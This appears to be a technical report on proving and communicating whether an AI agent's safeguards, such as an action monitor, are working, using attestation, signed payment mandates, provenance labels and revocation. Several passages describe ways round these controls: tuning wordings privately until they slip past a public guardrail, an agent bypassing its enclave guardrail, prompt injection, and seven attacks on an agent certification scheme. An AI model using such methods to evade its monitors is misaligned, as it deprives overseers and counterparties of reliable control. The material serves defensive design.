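The server cost $0.192 an hour, about 18.5 times the $0.0104 for a small ordinary server that could run the same agent. It cost more mainly because an enclave has to hold the guardrail's entire software in memory. For an agent that runs continuously, the difference is about $4.36 a day. The purchasing agent makes roughly 48 payments a day, so if its monitor fit on the same server, proof would add about 9 cents per payment.

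### Why the proof is not proof of safety

Llama Guard 3 missed 46% of the unsafe examples in these tests (recall 0.54), and about two in five of its warnings concerned safe text (precision 0.59). A user would receive an equally valid proof for every unsafe response it missed. Jin and colleagues warn against interpreting or advertising their system as proof of safety. Better guardrails may exist, but the proof cannot show how good a guardrail is.

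Because the guardrail is public, a dishonest developer can also try different wordings against it in private until one gets past, and then use that wording in the agent. Jin and colleagues give the example of a financial news agent that misleads its users while presenting valid proofs. They recommend that users accept only guardrails that the wider community considers good practice. This is reasonable advice, but users who follow it must rely on the judgment of the people who test guardrails.

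The agent is another weak point, because the TEE loads it after taking the measurement. An agent that can run commands inside the enclave might bypass the guardrail. Jin and colleagues suggest letting developers add prompts, but not their own code, to the measured program.

The proof also covers only what runs inside the enclave. GPT-5.1 and Llama Guard 3 ran on outside services. The public code shows which service the enclave contacted and what it requested, but not which model the service ran. Jin and colleagues leave users to decide whether to trust these services.

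In the Telegram demonstration, a user asks whether to put $20,000 of savings into a newly launched crypto token and asks for proof with the answer. The agent advises against it and adds a short summary that includes "tee_verified: true". Any chatbot could write those words, so the user needs the full signed document, which the wrapper adds without involving the model. In this version the document covers the answer but not the question, so a dishonest developer might present a genuine proof of "No, that's too risky" as the answer to a different question. For the same reason, a payment proof needs to cover the whole payment.

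### Certifying an agent's model and tools

Many agents acquire new tools while they run, so an agent can also change while the code that a TEE has measured stays the same. Zhou (2026), in *Governing Dynamic Capabilities*, argues that a TEE alone would not reveal this, and proposes an architecture with three guarantees. First, an agent's certificate is valid only for its exact model and set of tools, so any change requires new approval from a person or an organization. Second, others can check that the declared model produced a given output. Third, every exchange between agents leaves a signed record in a hash chain.

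Zhou tested the architecture on a research assistant made up of a coordinator and four specialist agents, using real calls to Claude models. The checks added about 10 milliseconds to a run of about 60 seconds, less than 0.02%. They raised no false alarms in 90 ordinary runs with 630 tool calls. In a separate test, the added time rose from about 7 milliseconds with 5 agents to about 30 with 20. That test used simulated tools, so it is weak evidence of how 20 agents would behave with real ones.

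Zhou then tried seven attacks on the five-agent system:

- giving an agent a tool outside its approved list
- replacing a tool's code but keeping its name
- swapping the declared model for another
- adding an agent without a valid chain of certificates
- delegating a task further down the chain than the certificates allow
- altering the log
- replacing an agent's output with text that its declared model had not written

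The architecture detected all seven attacks, while a standard login system and ordinary activity traces detected none. But Zhou designed the attacks around the guarantees, and the two alternatives were never meant to catch most of them. The system detected the replaced output only after the run, by running the declared model again on the same input and comparing the results. If malicious instructions are hidden in a web page or a tool's output, the records can help investigators trace what happened, but the architecture does not stop the attack.

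Checking a declared model by running it again needs no special hardware, but it works much better for some models than for others. Zhou sent nine models the same prompts repeatedly, using the settings that make their answers most consistent. Two answers from Claude Haiku 4.5 matched in 98.7% of their characters on average, and two from Kimi K2.5 in only 16.9%. Answers from different models matched in 11.4%. With the best single cutoff for all nine models, the rates of missed substitutions and false alarms add up to about 43% per comparison. Repeated checks are more informative. If a suspect model passes 50 independent checks, we can be 99% confident that it differs detectably from the declared model on at most about 9% of similar prompts.

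Like an autonomy certificate, this one would have stayed valid when the purchasing agent's monitor failed. Zhou also assumes that agents may be compromised but the people and organizations above them are not, and that whoever keeps the log, typically the company itself, omits nothing. The scheme therefore protects a company from its own agents, but a bank that distrusts the company needs evidence from another source.

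### Which safeguards can be attested

Remote attestation works best for safeguards that consist entirely of code. The table sorts the purchasing agent's possible safeguards, starting with those that hardware could prove the most about.

| Safeguard | What hardware can prove | What it cannot prove |
|---|---|---|
| A payment cap enforced by code | The approved code checked this payment against the cap | That the cap is low enough |
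| A monitor that uses an AI model | The approved program reviewed this payment and reached this verdict | That the verdict was right |
| A sandbox's network boundary | The protected environment started with the approved network rules | What the permitted services can reach |
| An alert to the manager | The program sent the alert | That she saw it |
| The manager's approval | Her device approved this exact payment | That she read it |

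A network boundary is only partly provable because it depends on equipment outside the measured computer. In Jin and colleagues' system, the script that starts the enclave also isolates it from the network, and the measurement includes that script. But the enclave still has to contact outside services, and a permitted service could forward messages anywhere. If the mistake in Anthropic's tests lay in the surrounding network, a proof of the sandbox's own code might not have revealed the open connection. Checking the connection itself still requires sending a test message to an outside address.

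Hardware can provide some proof of human approval. FIDO, a standard for logging in with a fingerprint or a security key, already uses attestation. Birkholz and colleagues explain that the device checks the fingerprint, so the website needs to know that the device is genuine. The manager's phone could similarly check her fingerprint and sign a record of the supplier, account number and amount. The bank would know that someone with her fingerprint had approved this exact payment on a genuine device.

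The bank would not know whether she had read the request, because her phone would produce the same proof for a careless tap. Planted errors can show how attentive she is over several weeks, but someone has to run those tests honestly. The bank therefore has to rely on a person's statement for this safeguard, and it matters who gives that statement.

### Hardware proof, signed credentials and inspection

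A bank can also accept a signed credential, in which the operator or an outside assessor makes a statement about the agent. *Agent Identity Framework* (Sharif, 2026) proposes an "agent passport" that links an agent's identity to a signing key, a trust level and the authority that issued it. The five trust levels range from unsigned to fully audited. Anyone with the issuer's public key can check the passport offline. Most of a passport is what Sharif calls "attestation", a signed claim whose value depends on who makes it, rather than "evidence", which others can check for themselves.

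Credentials cost little to issue, and they can cover things that hardware cannot measure. For example, an assessor can sign a statement that the company trains its night staff or requires approval for payments over $5,000. The signature also makes it harder for the issuer to deny the statement later, so even a self-issued credential has some value in a dispute. However, a credential records only what the issuer believed when signing it. Issuers can withdraw a credential, but at 02:10 nobody knew there was a reason to.

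The standards for these credentials are at different stages. Otsuka and colleagues consider only one kind ready for use, credentials that identify a running program, and they note that these do not show what the program will do next. *Entity Attestation Token (EAT) Profile for Autonomous AI Agents* (Messous, 2026) proposes standard claims about a model's integrity, the origin of its training data and the limits on its access to data, but none about a monitor's condition. An earlier proposal for describing agents' abilities, IETF's *Capability Attestation Extensions for the Entity Attestation Token (EAT)*, is no longer active. Adoption is low among the tools that agents use. Sharif surveyed more than 1,900 servers that offer tools through the Model Context Protocol, a common way to connect tools to AI models, and found that 99.4% had no cryptographic way to prove their identity.

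The oldest method is to send an auditor. An auditor can read the monitor's code, plant errors in the manager's queue, watch a drill, and ask whether anyone can make payments without going through the monitor. That last question matters because even a perfect proof about one payment route doesn't cover the others. An auditor can also notice problems that nobody thought to measure. But visits are rare. An auditor who observes the company on five randomly chosen nights a year has about a 1.4% chance of being there on the night of a particular failure, so evidence about the other nights has to come from records.

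| Method | Whom the bank must trust | Best suited to |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware proof | The hardware's maker or the cloud provider, the verifier, and whoever approved the code | Checking that code reviewed one particular payment |
| Operator's credential | The operator | Putting the operator's promises on record |
| Assessor's credential | The assessor, and the operator to change nothing important afterward | Rules and procedures that change slowly |
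| Inspection | The auditor's skill and independence, and that the visit was typical | Human attention and ways around the safeguards |

The case for hardware proof is strongest when the bank suspects the operator of lying, because the operator cannot forge the signature without breaking the hardware. Birkholz and colleagues note that physical possession of a device makes some attacks possible, so a proof from a server in the company's own basement deserves less trust than one from a cloud provider's data center. Jin and colleagues trust Amazon to measure the code correctly and protect the keys. They see this as an advantage, since their agent already runs on Amazon's servers, but a user who distrusts Amazon gains little from the proof.

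A demand for proof can also force an operator to reveal too much. *Privacy Framework for Remote ATtestation procedureS* (Ounsworth and Tschofenig, 2026) describes "coercive" uses, in which a verifier or relying party extracts sensitive details that the other side would not otherwise disclose. A large bank could do this to a small supplier. Credentials reveal less, because the assessor can see the details and sign only the conclusion.

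The methods work better together than alone. Laurie (2026) proposes a format in which a provider states its privacy and security claims, and outside evaluators check them against evidence from the hardware. The invented company could divide the work similarly. An auditor would read the monitor's code, test it with planted errors, and publish the fingerprint of the approved version along with the share of errors it caught. For each payment, the TEE would then prove that this version had reviewed it. The auditor would need to repeat this work only when the code or its use changed, and the bank would not have to judge the code.

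With this arrangement, the company could still have shown its bank a valid credential and a good inspection report at 02:10, but not a signed review of the payment, so the bank could have held the money. If the monitor had been working and had flagged the payment, the bank would have learned this from the signed verdict even if the alert never reached the manager's phone. If the monitor had passed a bad payment, the bank would have received a valid proof, along with the auditor's estimate of how often the monitor makes that mistake.

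## Sending the status with requests and outputs

A status helps a supplier or a bank only if it arrives with the order or payment it applies to. Recipients often answer an agent's requests, such as payment instructions, within seconds, so they need a current status they can check at once. People copy, edit and reuse other outputs, such as contracts and computer code, long after the run has ended, so the status label has to stay attached to the output throughout.

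### How a payment shows whether a person approved it

The Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) is an open set of rules for payments that AI agents make on people's behalf. Google announced it in September 2025. When Google released version 0.2, it donated the protocol to the FIDO Alliance, the industry association behind the FIDO login standard. The FIDO Alliance (2026) plans to develop standards from AP2 and a similar contribution from Mastercard, so the details of AP2 may change.

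In AP2's *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation*, an agent proves its authority with mandates, signed statements of what it may buy or pay. The checkout mandate goes to the merchant, and the payment mandate goes to the companies that handle the money. An open mandate sets limits, such as a list of acceptable items or a maximum amount, while a closed mandate covers one particular purchase.

In the "human present" mode, the user sees the final purchase and signs the closed mandates. In the "human not present" mode, the user signs open mandates in advance, and the agent later signs the closed ones. Suppose the invented company's 02:10 payment is for printer paper, and the manager set the limits the evening before. Based on AP2's *Flow Examples*, the purchase would go roughly like this:

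1. At 18:00 the agent drafts open mandates for 50 boxes of paper from either of two suppliers, for at most $2,000.
2. The manager reads these limits on a "trusted surface", a screen that no language model may operate, and confirms them with a fingerprint scan. The signed mandates contain the agent's public key, so no other agent can use them.
3. At 02:10 the agent puts together an order, and the supplier signs its details, including the price.
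4. The agent signs a closed checkout mandate and a closed payment mandate. Both contain a hash of the supplier's signed details, and each is tied to the open mandate behind it.
5. The agent sends the payment mandates to the company that holds the payment credentials, here the bank, and receives a payment token.
6. The agent sends the token and the checkout mandates to the supplier, which checks them and starts the payment.

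Recipients get a closed mandate in either mode, so they have to tell the modes apart by who signed it and what came with it. If a person was present, the signature traces back to the user. If not, the agent signs with its key, and an open mandate that the user authorized must accompany the closed one. A closed checkout mandate has the type "mandate.checkout.1", and an open one has "mandate.checkout.open.1".

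| Recipient | Checks in both modes | Extra checks when no human is present |
|---|---|---|
| Merchant | The mandate is valid and matches the latest version of the order | The order meets every limit in the open checkout mandate |
| Credential provider (here the bank) and, if involved, the payment network | The payment mandate is valid | The payment meets every limit in the open payment mandate |
| Merchant's payment processor | The payment token is for this order | The token is also tied to the open mandates |

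AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* requires ordinary code to make these checks, even if the recipient is an AI agent, so a persuasive message from the buyer's agent should not affect the result.

AP2's *Agent Authorization* allows two arrangements for "human present" purchases. An outside issuer can vouch for the user's signing credential, or the company that provides the agent can sign after showing the user the purchase on its own trusted surface. A merchant that accepts the second arrangement trusts that the company obtained the user's consent.

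The mode's only information about oversight is whether a person approved this exact purchase or just set limits beforehand. In the status record, this belongs under the approval gate for payments. AP2's mandates have no field for a monitor or a sandbox. At 02:10, every signature would be valid and the order would be within its limits, just as at 01:50.

AP2's design explains this omission. It assumes that nobody can reliably prevent prompt injection, in which instructions hidden in a web page or message take over an agent. AP2 therefore treats every agent as a possible attacker and limits the damage it can do. Kaushik, the FIDO Alliance's chief technology officer, says AP2 establishes who may do what, for whom and under what constraints.

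For some purchases that may be enough, because the agent could spend no more than $2,000 under this mandate, however long its monitor was off. But a monitor can also catch mistakes within the limits, such as ordering paper that the company already has. A supplier that might have to take the paper back has reason to care about such mistakes too.

### Adding the monitor to a payment

A company could put the monitor's condition in a payment mandate's optional field for risk signals, but the trusted surface collects these signals when it creates the mandate. For the paper order, it did this at 18:00, eight hours before the monitor failed.

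A new kind of limit would work better, and anyone can define one for AP2 by giving it a unique name, a format and a rule for checking it. The company could define a limit that allows a payment only if the monitor's signed review of that order comes with it. The manager would then make the review a condition of her consent.

Recipients must treat any limit they do not recognize as failed, so a supplier unfamiliar with this one could not ignore it. The supplier could return an "unresolved_constraint" error, which AP2 allows as a signal to bring the user back to approve the final purchase. At 02:10 the agent would have no review to send, and the order would wait for the manager.

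Until suppliers adopted the new limit, though, all the agent's night orders would wait, even those the monitor had reviewed. The company would also have to define the limit so that the agent could not withhold it, because AP2 lets agents hide parts of a mandate that a recipient does not need, such as the names of other permitted merchants.

A shorter expiry would help a little. AP2 recommends that an open mandate last only as long as the task needs, and the sample mandates in its documentation last one hour. If the manager wanted purchases only during the evening, a mandate that expired at midnight would have prevented the 02:10 payment.

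### Signed requests and description files

Agents also send many requests that involve no payment, such as asking for a price or booking a delivery. HTTP Message Signatures, an internet standard from 2024, lets a sender sign chosen parts of a web request. These can include the address, the headers (labeled lines that come before the contents), and a fingerprint of the contents. The recipient looks up the sender's public key and uses it to check that nobody has changed the signed parts. A valid signature shows who sent the request, but not whether anything was monitoring the agent.

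The standard has no field for oversight status, but a company could add a header for it. The signature must cover this header, because otherwise a system between the two companies could remove it without invalidating the signature. A signed status can still be outdated, so the 02:10 payment would have carried the status "monitored" with a valid signature.

Recipients can find a sender's keys in a description file that the sender publishes. The Universal Commerce Protocol, or UCP (2026), is a set of rules for shopping through AI agents that works with AP2. A shopping platform that uses UCP publishes a profile containing its public keys at a standard web address. A business must return an error if it cannot find the key for a mandate or if the signature is invalid. Agent2Agent, a protocol for communication between agents, uses a similar file called an agent card, which lists an agent's provider,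 skills and login methods. The standard fields in these files describe what the agent or platform can do and how to connect to it, but not whether a safeguard is working.

A description file is a poor place for a safeguard's current status because recipients may keep a copy for hours or days. If the supplier had fetched a file at 18:00 that listed the monitor as in force, its copy would have been wrong by 02:10. The file is better suited to facts that change slowly, such as which safeguards the agent normally has, who operates them, and which key signs their status. It could also give an address where recipients can request the current status.

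A profile can also help a recipient interpret a missing status. Under UCP, the business reads the platform's profile and works out which features both sides support. If both support AP2 mandates, the business must not complete a purchase without a mandate. An oversight status could work the same way. If the company promised in its profile to send a status with every order, the supplier would know that a missing status was a fault. A company could avoid this by never making the promise, so the supplier also needs a rule for orders from companies that haven't made it.

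### What a recipient can do with a status

A recipient can accept a request, accept it within limits, ask for a person, or refuse. The choice depends on how costly the action would be to reverse, as well as on the status. The invented supplier might adopt these rules:

| Monitor's status sent with the order | Small order | Large order |
|---|---|---|
| In force, with a signed review of this order | Accept | Accept |
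| In force when last tested, but no review of this order | Accept | Ask for a person |
| Degraded | Accept, up to a daily total | Ask for a person |
| Off, unknown or missing | Ask for a person | Ask for a person |
| Invalid signature, or a status that belongs to another order | Refuse | Refuse |

These rules would partly protect the supplier even from a failure that nobody had detected. At 02:10 the company would have had no signed review to send, so a large order would have gone to a person, but a small one would have gone through.

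The supplier should not treat "off" more harshly than a missing status. If it did, a company that reported a failure would lose orders it could have kept by reporting nothing. But asking for a person every time the status is missing may be impractical at first, because AP2 and the common description files have no place for a status. The supplier could instead keep its ordinary limits for orders with no status or with the monitor off, and offer higher limits or faster shipping to companies that prove their monitor is working.

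A request meant for a person also has to reach one. If the supplier sends a question to an email address that the purchasing agent answers, the agent might approve its own order. AP2 avoids this by keeping language models off the trusted surface. A supplier that does not use AP2 could call a phone number it already has on file. The manager is asleep at 02:10, so the order would wait until morning. The delay matters little for printer paper, but the company could lose a discount that expires at 03:00.

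AP2 supports some of these responses better than others. A merchant can reject a purchase or send it back for a person's approval. But AP2's receipts show only success or an error, so a supplier that wanted to accept half an order would have to reject it and offer a smaller one.

### Combining statuses along a chain

Several agents may handle one job. For example, the purchasing agent might place an order with the supplier's sales agent, which books a delivery through a carrier's agent. As with the links of a monitor, the chain takes the worst status of any agent in it. If the carrier's monitor is off, the status of the whole chain is "off".

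Coverage can be worse than the weakest member's. Suppose each of the three agents has a monitor that covers 90% of its jobs. If the gaps are independent, the share of jobs monitored at every stage is

0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.729

If three companies' agents each handle one stage of a job, and each company independently monitors 90% of jobs, only 72.9% of jobs are monitored at all three stages. Reporting the lowest individual rate, 90%, would therefore be misleading. With ten such agents, the share of fully monitored jobs falls to about 35%. To monitor 90% of jobs at all three stages, each company would need to cover about 96.5%.

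The gaps may not be independent. If all three companies use the same monitoring service, a single failure could affect every stage. The table compares independent gaps with the two extremes, again with 90% coverage for each agent.

| When the gaps happen | Jobs monitored at every stage | Jobs monitored at no stage |
|---|---|---|
| Never on the same job | 70% | 0% |
| Independently | 72.9% | 0.1% |
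| Always on the same jobs | 90% | 10% |

A shared monitoring service gives the highest share of fully monitored jobs, but it leaves one job in ten with no monitoring at all, compared with one in a thousand when the gaps at each stage are independent. A bank that worries about a serious error passing every stage might well prefer independent gaps, even though fewer of its jobs would be fully monitored.

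For this reason, companies should pass on separate entries instead of one combined figure. Each agent's operator could sign an entry that includes the job number and a fingerprint of the previous entry, much as AP2 ties a closed mandate to an open one. The last recipient could then see which stage had a gap and whether two stages relied on the same service. The combined status should expire as soon as any entry does, and if an operator adds no entry, the chain's status is "unknown". AP2 does not yet provide for this; version 0.2 does not cover one shopping agent passing its mandate to another.

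A later monitor can partly make up for a gap in earlier monitoring. The supplier's monitor might flag an order for 5,000 boxes of paper even if nothing at the purchasing company had reviewed it. But it has no access to that company's budget or paper stock, so it would probably miss an unneeded order for 50 boxes.

### Labels on documents and media

The Coalition for Content Provenance and Authenticity (C2PA) publishes an open standard for recording how a file was made. C2PA's *A New Implementation Guide for Content Credentials* (2026) reports more than 500 members and over 6,000 affiliates. Software that follows the standard produces a signed record called a Content Credential, usually stored inside the file. The record contains assertions (statements such as when the file was made and with which tool) and a fingerprint of the file's content.

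Version 2.4 of the standard includes an assertion for AI disclosure. It is new, and C2PA's *Content Credentials* (2026), the January edition of the standard, does not list it. According to C2PA's *Use of Content Credentials to identify synthetic and non-synthetic content* (2026), the assertion can give the AI model, the scientific field of the content and the level of human oversight. Google (2026) has published code for handling the assertion, which lists three values for the oversight field, "humanOversightLevel":

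- "fully_autonomous"
- "prompt_guided"
- "human_validated"

Only the model type is mandatory, so a file can have a valid AI disclosure without an oversight level. The recipient should then treat the level as unknown. The values can also overlap. If a manager asks an agent to write a contract and then checks the result, both "prompt_guided" and "human_validated" seem to apply, but the field holds only one value.

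The field describes people's part in producing the content, not the safeguards on the agent. If the purchasing agent had emailed one PDF order at 01:50 and another at 02:10, both would probably be marked "fully_autonomous", although the monitor would have reviewed only the first. The value "human_validated" also does not show who validated the content or what they checked.

Other parts of the standard are more precise. A Content Credential can list each action, such as creating or editing, and an AI disclosure attaches to a particular action. The record can also identify which paragraphs of a PDF AI wrote. A report could therefore show that AI drafted the summary and a person edited it.

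Software can also add its own fields to an action. The invented company could include a job number that links to the job's status record. This would probably be more useful than the oversight level, because a reader could look up the monitor's condition at the time, including anything the company discovered about it later.

C2PA and Google do not yet agree on where to put the scientific field. C2PA's example places it outside a group of fields called the content profile, while Google's code places it inside, so a program written for one arrangement might miss the field in the other. Both place the oversight level inside the content profile.

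Text is harder to label than images, sound or video. *Media Integrity and Authentication* (Young, Vaughan and colleagues, 2026), a Microsoft study, explains that signed records work only for text in formats that can hold them, such as Office documents and PDFs. C2PA added support for plain text documents in version 2.3, but the purchasing agent could still label a PDF order more easily than the email that carried it.

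### Labels on code

Most programmers keep their code in Git, which stores each set of changes as a commit with a message. The message can end with lines called trailers, each of which gives a name and a value. Claude Code normally adds a "Co-Authored-By" trailer that names Claude, though users can turn this off. The Linux kernel project asks contributors who use AI tools to add an "Assisted-by" trailer that names the tool and the model version. Neither trailer records whether a person approved the agent's commands or whether the agent ran in a sandbox.

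An older kernel trailer, "Reviewed-by", conveys more about oversight because it names a person who, by adding it, declares that they have done a technical review and know of no problem that should keep the change out. The project calls this declaration the "Reviewer's statement of oversight". C2PA's "human_validated" includes neither a name nor a comparable declaration. The kernel project also does not let AI agents add "Signed-off-by", the trailer in which a contributor certifies that they have the right to submit the code.

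Reviewing the code is still different from overseeing the agent. An agent might read private files outside its sandbox and then write a good patch, which a reviewer could truthfully approve without learning about the files. A company could add its own trailer with the run number so that an auditor could find the matching status record.

### How labels get lost or misused

People often remove labels by accident. A screenshot of a document does not include its Content Credential, and software that converts a file may drop it. In Git, programmers often combine several commits into one before merging them. If they write a new message for the combined commit, the old trailers can disappear. Copying a file into another project without its history also loses the trailers.

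A missing label is therefore weak evidence, because a document without one may be a person's work or an agent's work that has lost its label. Young and colleagues warn that the public might also start to distrust genuine media that never had a record.

For images, sound and video, they recommend adding an imperceptible watermark that links to a stored copy of the record. If someone strips the record from the file, software can detect the watermark and retrieve the copy. Watermarks work less well for text, because detection is unreliable for short passages and paraphrasing can remove the watermark. A company that sends orders and contracts would do better to number them and let recipients look up the record for each one.

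A Content Credential can't be moved to a different file, because the fingerprint would no longer match. Git trailers have much less protection. Changing a trailer changes the commit's identifier, which Git calculates partly from the commit message, but anyone can write a new commit and put a respected reviewer's name in its trailer. Even if the author signs the commit, the signature doesn't show that the reviewer agreed.

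Genuine labels can also mislead. Young and colleagues describe "reversal" attacks, which make authentic content appear synthetic or synthetic content appear authentic. For example, someone could use AI to retouch one corner of a real photograph, and viewers who saw the AI label might dismiss the whole picture. Young and colleagues recommend showing where the edits are. Someone could misuse an oversight label in a similar way by having an agent change one comma in a carefully reviewed report, after which the newest entry could accurately read "fully_autonomous".

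False entries are the most serious weakness for oversight, because a company gains by writing "human_validated" even when it is untrue. C2PA's *Content Credentials*, an earlier edition of the standard, says that its specifications should not judge whether the information in a record is good or bad. Validation establishes that the assertions belong to the file and that nobody has altered them, so a record with a false oversight level can pass.

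The signer may not vouch for the oversight level. The Content Authenticity Initiative's *Writing assertions and actions* distinguishes the signer's own assertions from "gathered" ones, which come from elsewhere, such as information that a person enters. The standard does not attribute gathered assertions to the signer. If an employee ticked a box marked "validated by a human", the resulting assertion could be a gathered one. A recipient should check which kind it is before relying on it.

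Since version 2.3, C2PA's conformance program has set security levels for signing certificates, which helps recipients judge how well a signer protects its key. But a company with a well-protected key can still sign a false oversight level.

*Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (Golaszewski, 2026) summarizes a technical study by eleven researchers, who advise against relying on C2PA yet for high-stakes uses such as financial disclosures or legal evidence. A bank should therefore ask for a signed review of a large payment before releasing it, even if the attached invoice has a valid "human_validated" label.

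## Correcting a status after others have relied on it

When the invented company detects the failure at 02:30, its bank and up to five suppliers already have messages marked "monitored". How long they keep relying on that mark depends partly on whether the company had set its status statements to expire after a few minutes or to last for a day or longer unless it revokes them.

### Expiry and revocation

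Websites face the same choice. A web certificate is a signed statement that helps a browser confirm it has reached the real site. If someone steals the site's secret key, the issuer revokes the certificate, and browsers have to find out. Looker, Bastian and Bormann (2026), in *Token Status List (TSL)*, compare ways to inform browsers. A list of all revoked certificates becomes unwieldy as it grows. With the Online Certificate Status Protocol (OCSP), the browser checks one certificate at a time, which reveals to a third party which site the user is visiting. Websites can fetch a certificate's status themselves and pass it on, but then it is less current. Short-lived credentials need little or no revocation, but the issuer has to keep replacing them.

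Online status checks and expiry dates can both cause outages. In November 2020, an Apple server that checked software developers' certificates slowed down, and apps on many Macs were slow to open or did not open at all. Earlier that year, Microsoft Teams went down for hours because Microsoft had let a certificate expire. Browsers have often avoided outages from failed online checks by accepting a certificate when the OCSP server, which reports whether it has been revoked, does not respond. But an attacker who can block the response can keep using a revoked certificate.

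Looker and colleagues propose a compromise, which is now awaiting publication as an internet standard. Each credential, or token, has a position in a signed list of bits, and a recipient downloads the whole list and looks up that position. The host learns that someone fetched the list, but not which token they were checking. They report that a list covering one million tokens, with 1% revoked, compresses to 13.7 kilobytes, compared with 157.7 kilobytes for a list of the revoked tokens' identifiers. A bank that fetched the smaller list every five minutes would download about 4 megabytes a day, plus signatures.

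| Method | Traffic | Privacy | If a server fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Statements that last five minutes | The operator signs 288 a day for each agent | Recipients don't have to contact anyone | Statements expire, and monitored agents appear unmonitored |
| Long-lived statement, with a query for each action | One query per action | The status service learns who deals with which agent | The recipient has to wait, refuse or guess |
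| Long-lived statement, with a status list | One small download per recipient every few minutes | The host learns who fetched the list, but not why | The recipient can use its copy until it expires |

The privacy benefit depends on many agents sharing a list. If the invented company published a list for its only purchasing agent, fetching it would reveal that the recipient was dealing with that agent. The format allows only one status per token, so each safeguard would need its own token. The standard value "suspended" would suit a monitor that the company expects to restore. A recipient that cannot establish a token's status should reject the token, which fits the rule that "unknown" never counts as "in force".

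### How many actions can pass as monitored

Suppose the company detects a failure after *D* minutes and recipients can rely on a statement for *L* minutes after it is signed. In the worst case, the company signs a statement just before it detects the failure. An agent that takes *r* actions a minute can then take

*r* × (*D* + *L*)

actions that pass as monitored, unless the monitor is restored first. With *D* = 30 and *L* = 5, the purchasing agent could take about 23 such actions in 35 minutes. With a 24-hour statement signed at midnight and no revocation check, all 120 could pass.

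| Arrangement | Longest time after the failure | Actions that can pass as monitored |
|---|---|---|
| 24-hour statement, no revocation check | The full 3 hours | 120 |
| 24-hour statement, status list up to 10 minutes old | 40 minutes | About 27 |
| Five-minute statement | 35 minutes | About 23 |
| 24-hour statement, notice to recipients within a minute | 31 minutes | About 21 |
| Five-minute statement, issued only when the monitor completes a review | 5 minutes | About 3 |

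A status list can be ten minutes old even if the company issues a new one every five minutes. A recipient might fetch a copy just before the next list appears and then keep it for five minutes. Looker and colleagues recommend counting those five minutes from when the recipient fetched the list, because this spreads the traffic. Recipients that need fresher information can count from when the company issued the list.

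When detection takes half an hour, giving statements a very short lifetime helps little. Cutting the lifetime from five minutes to one would prevent fewer than three actions from passing as monitored, while halving the detection time would prevent ten. The last arrangement in the table does much better because new statements stop when reviews stop, so nobody has to detect the failure.

Verik's *The Revocation Horizon* describes a similar design by Saurabh Deochake, in which an agent's credentials stay valid only while the party that authorized it keeps issuing signed heartbeats. Recipients need only a stored public key and a clock to check the heartbeats. To use this design for oversight status, the company would have to tie the heartbeats to completed reviews.

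### Push notices between organizations

A company can also notify recipients as soon as it learns of a change. Sharif recommends combining these push notices with a status list that recipients check, because his sample agent passport lasts three months. He argues against requiring an online check for every action because that would create a dependency and a bottleneck.

The OpenID Foundation, which develops login standards, already has a system for push notices. People often stay logged in to a service for days or weeks, and Help Net Security's *OpenID Foundation sets new standards for real-time security event sharing* explains that services relying on another company's login had no way to receive security updates during that time. With the foundation's Shared Signals Framework, a receiver requests certain types of event from a transmitter, which sends them as signed messages.

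*OpenID Continuous Access Evaluation Profile 1.0* (Cappalli and Tulshibagwale, 2025) defines eight types of event, including one for a device that stops complying with security rules. For example, if an employee takes a laptop out of a trusted location, the employer can notify the online services it uses so that they can restrict its access. The event gives the device's previous and current status. It can also give separate explanations for administrators and users, and the times of the change and the notice, which are 168 seconds apart in the standard's example.

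A receiver that gets no notices cannot distinguish an unchanged status from a failed connection. *CAEP Interoperability Profile 1.0* (Tulshibagwale, Deshpande and Schreiber, 2026) addresses this by requiring transmitters to send a test event whenever a receiver requests one. The profile is still a draft. The foundation opened its final review in July 2026, but in September the working group decided to make changes and restart the review.

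AI agents could use the same system. IETF's *AI-Auth* (2026), a draft on how agents log in and get permissions, allows any agent, tool or service to subscribe to these events. A recipient that learns of a relevant change should restrict access, for example by ending sessions, reducing privileges or rechecking its policy. The draft's examples are revoked sessions, disabled accounts and higher risk levels, and don't include failed safeguards.

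Nobody seems to have proposed a standard event for an agent's safeguards. When the Shared Signals working group discussed agents in September 2025, participants raised questions about how to identify an agent and on whose behalf it acts (OpenID Foundation, *Call notes*, 2025). Sharif's *Agent Event Behaviour Analysis (AEBA)* (2026) proposes signed events about unusual behavior by agents, but an agent can behave normally while its monitor is off. The nearest existing substitute is Cappalli and Tulshibagwale's event for a change in risk level, which can be low, medium or high. A change to "high" would alert the bank, but the bank would not learn from it which safeguard had failed or which payment to examine.

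IDPro's *Assembly Required* argues that agent identity has an "assembly gap" rather than a standards gap, because the necessary standards already exist. That seems largely right for delivering a notice about a safeguard, but companies would still have to agree on its contents. The invented company's notice to its bank might look like this:

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Agent | Purchasing agent 3.2, instance 1 |
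| Safeguard | Action monitor 1.8 |
| Previous condition | In force |
| Current condition | Off |
| Actions affected | All |
| Last known to work | 01:59 (last completed review) |
| Failure detected | 02:30 |
| Notice sent | 02:31 |
| Reason | Failed test; cause unknown |
| Messages to you with a false status | The 02:10 payment, with its reference number |
| Agent's current limits | None; payments still allowed |
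| Contact | The company's night duty line |

This differs from the device event, which allows only "compliant" and "not compliant" and so cannot express "degraded" or "unknown". The device event also has a single time for the change, but at 02:31 the company knows only when the monitor last worked and when the company detected the failure.

### Correcting the 20 actions

The company has already sent out 20 actions with a false mark, and a notice about the monitor's current condition does not correct them. The company must deal with these actions in five steps.

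1. **Find the actions.** The company searches the agent's log for actions marked "monitored" that have no matching review, starting from the last completed review at 01:59. It compares the results with the bank's and mail gateway's records in case the log is incomplete. It finds 1 payment, 5 emails and 14 internal steps. It also has to trace the effects of the internal steps. If the agent changed a supplier's account number at 02:20, a payment at 09:00 could go to the wrong account even though the monitor was working again.

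2. **Notify the bank and the suppliers.** The company contacts the bank first, before checking the payment, because the bank may have little time left to stop it. The notice explains that nothing reviewed the payment and that nobody has yet found an error. Each supplier learns which email was affected and whether to wait before shipping. A person or a separate program should send the notices, since the agent's own messages are in doubt. They should be signed and use a channel agreed in advance, because criminals also send urgent messages about mistaken payments. Recipients should acknowledge the notice and pass it on to anyone they gave the false status to, such as a carrier.

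3. **Mark the stored outputs.** The company adds a correction to its copies of the emails and any files the agent produced. It cannot change signed labels or reach every copy, but if the outputs carry a job number, it can also correct the linked status record.

4. **Review the payment.** Someone compares the amount, the account number and the order with independent records. If the payment is wrong, the company asks the bank to cancel it or try to recover the money. The monitor can review the other 19 actions after 05:00. Their status should then be "reviewed later", not "monitored", because a late review could not have stopped them.

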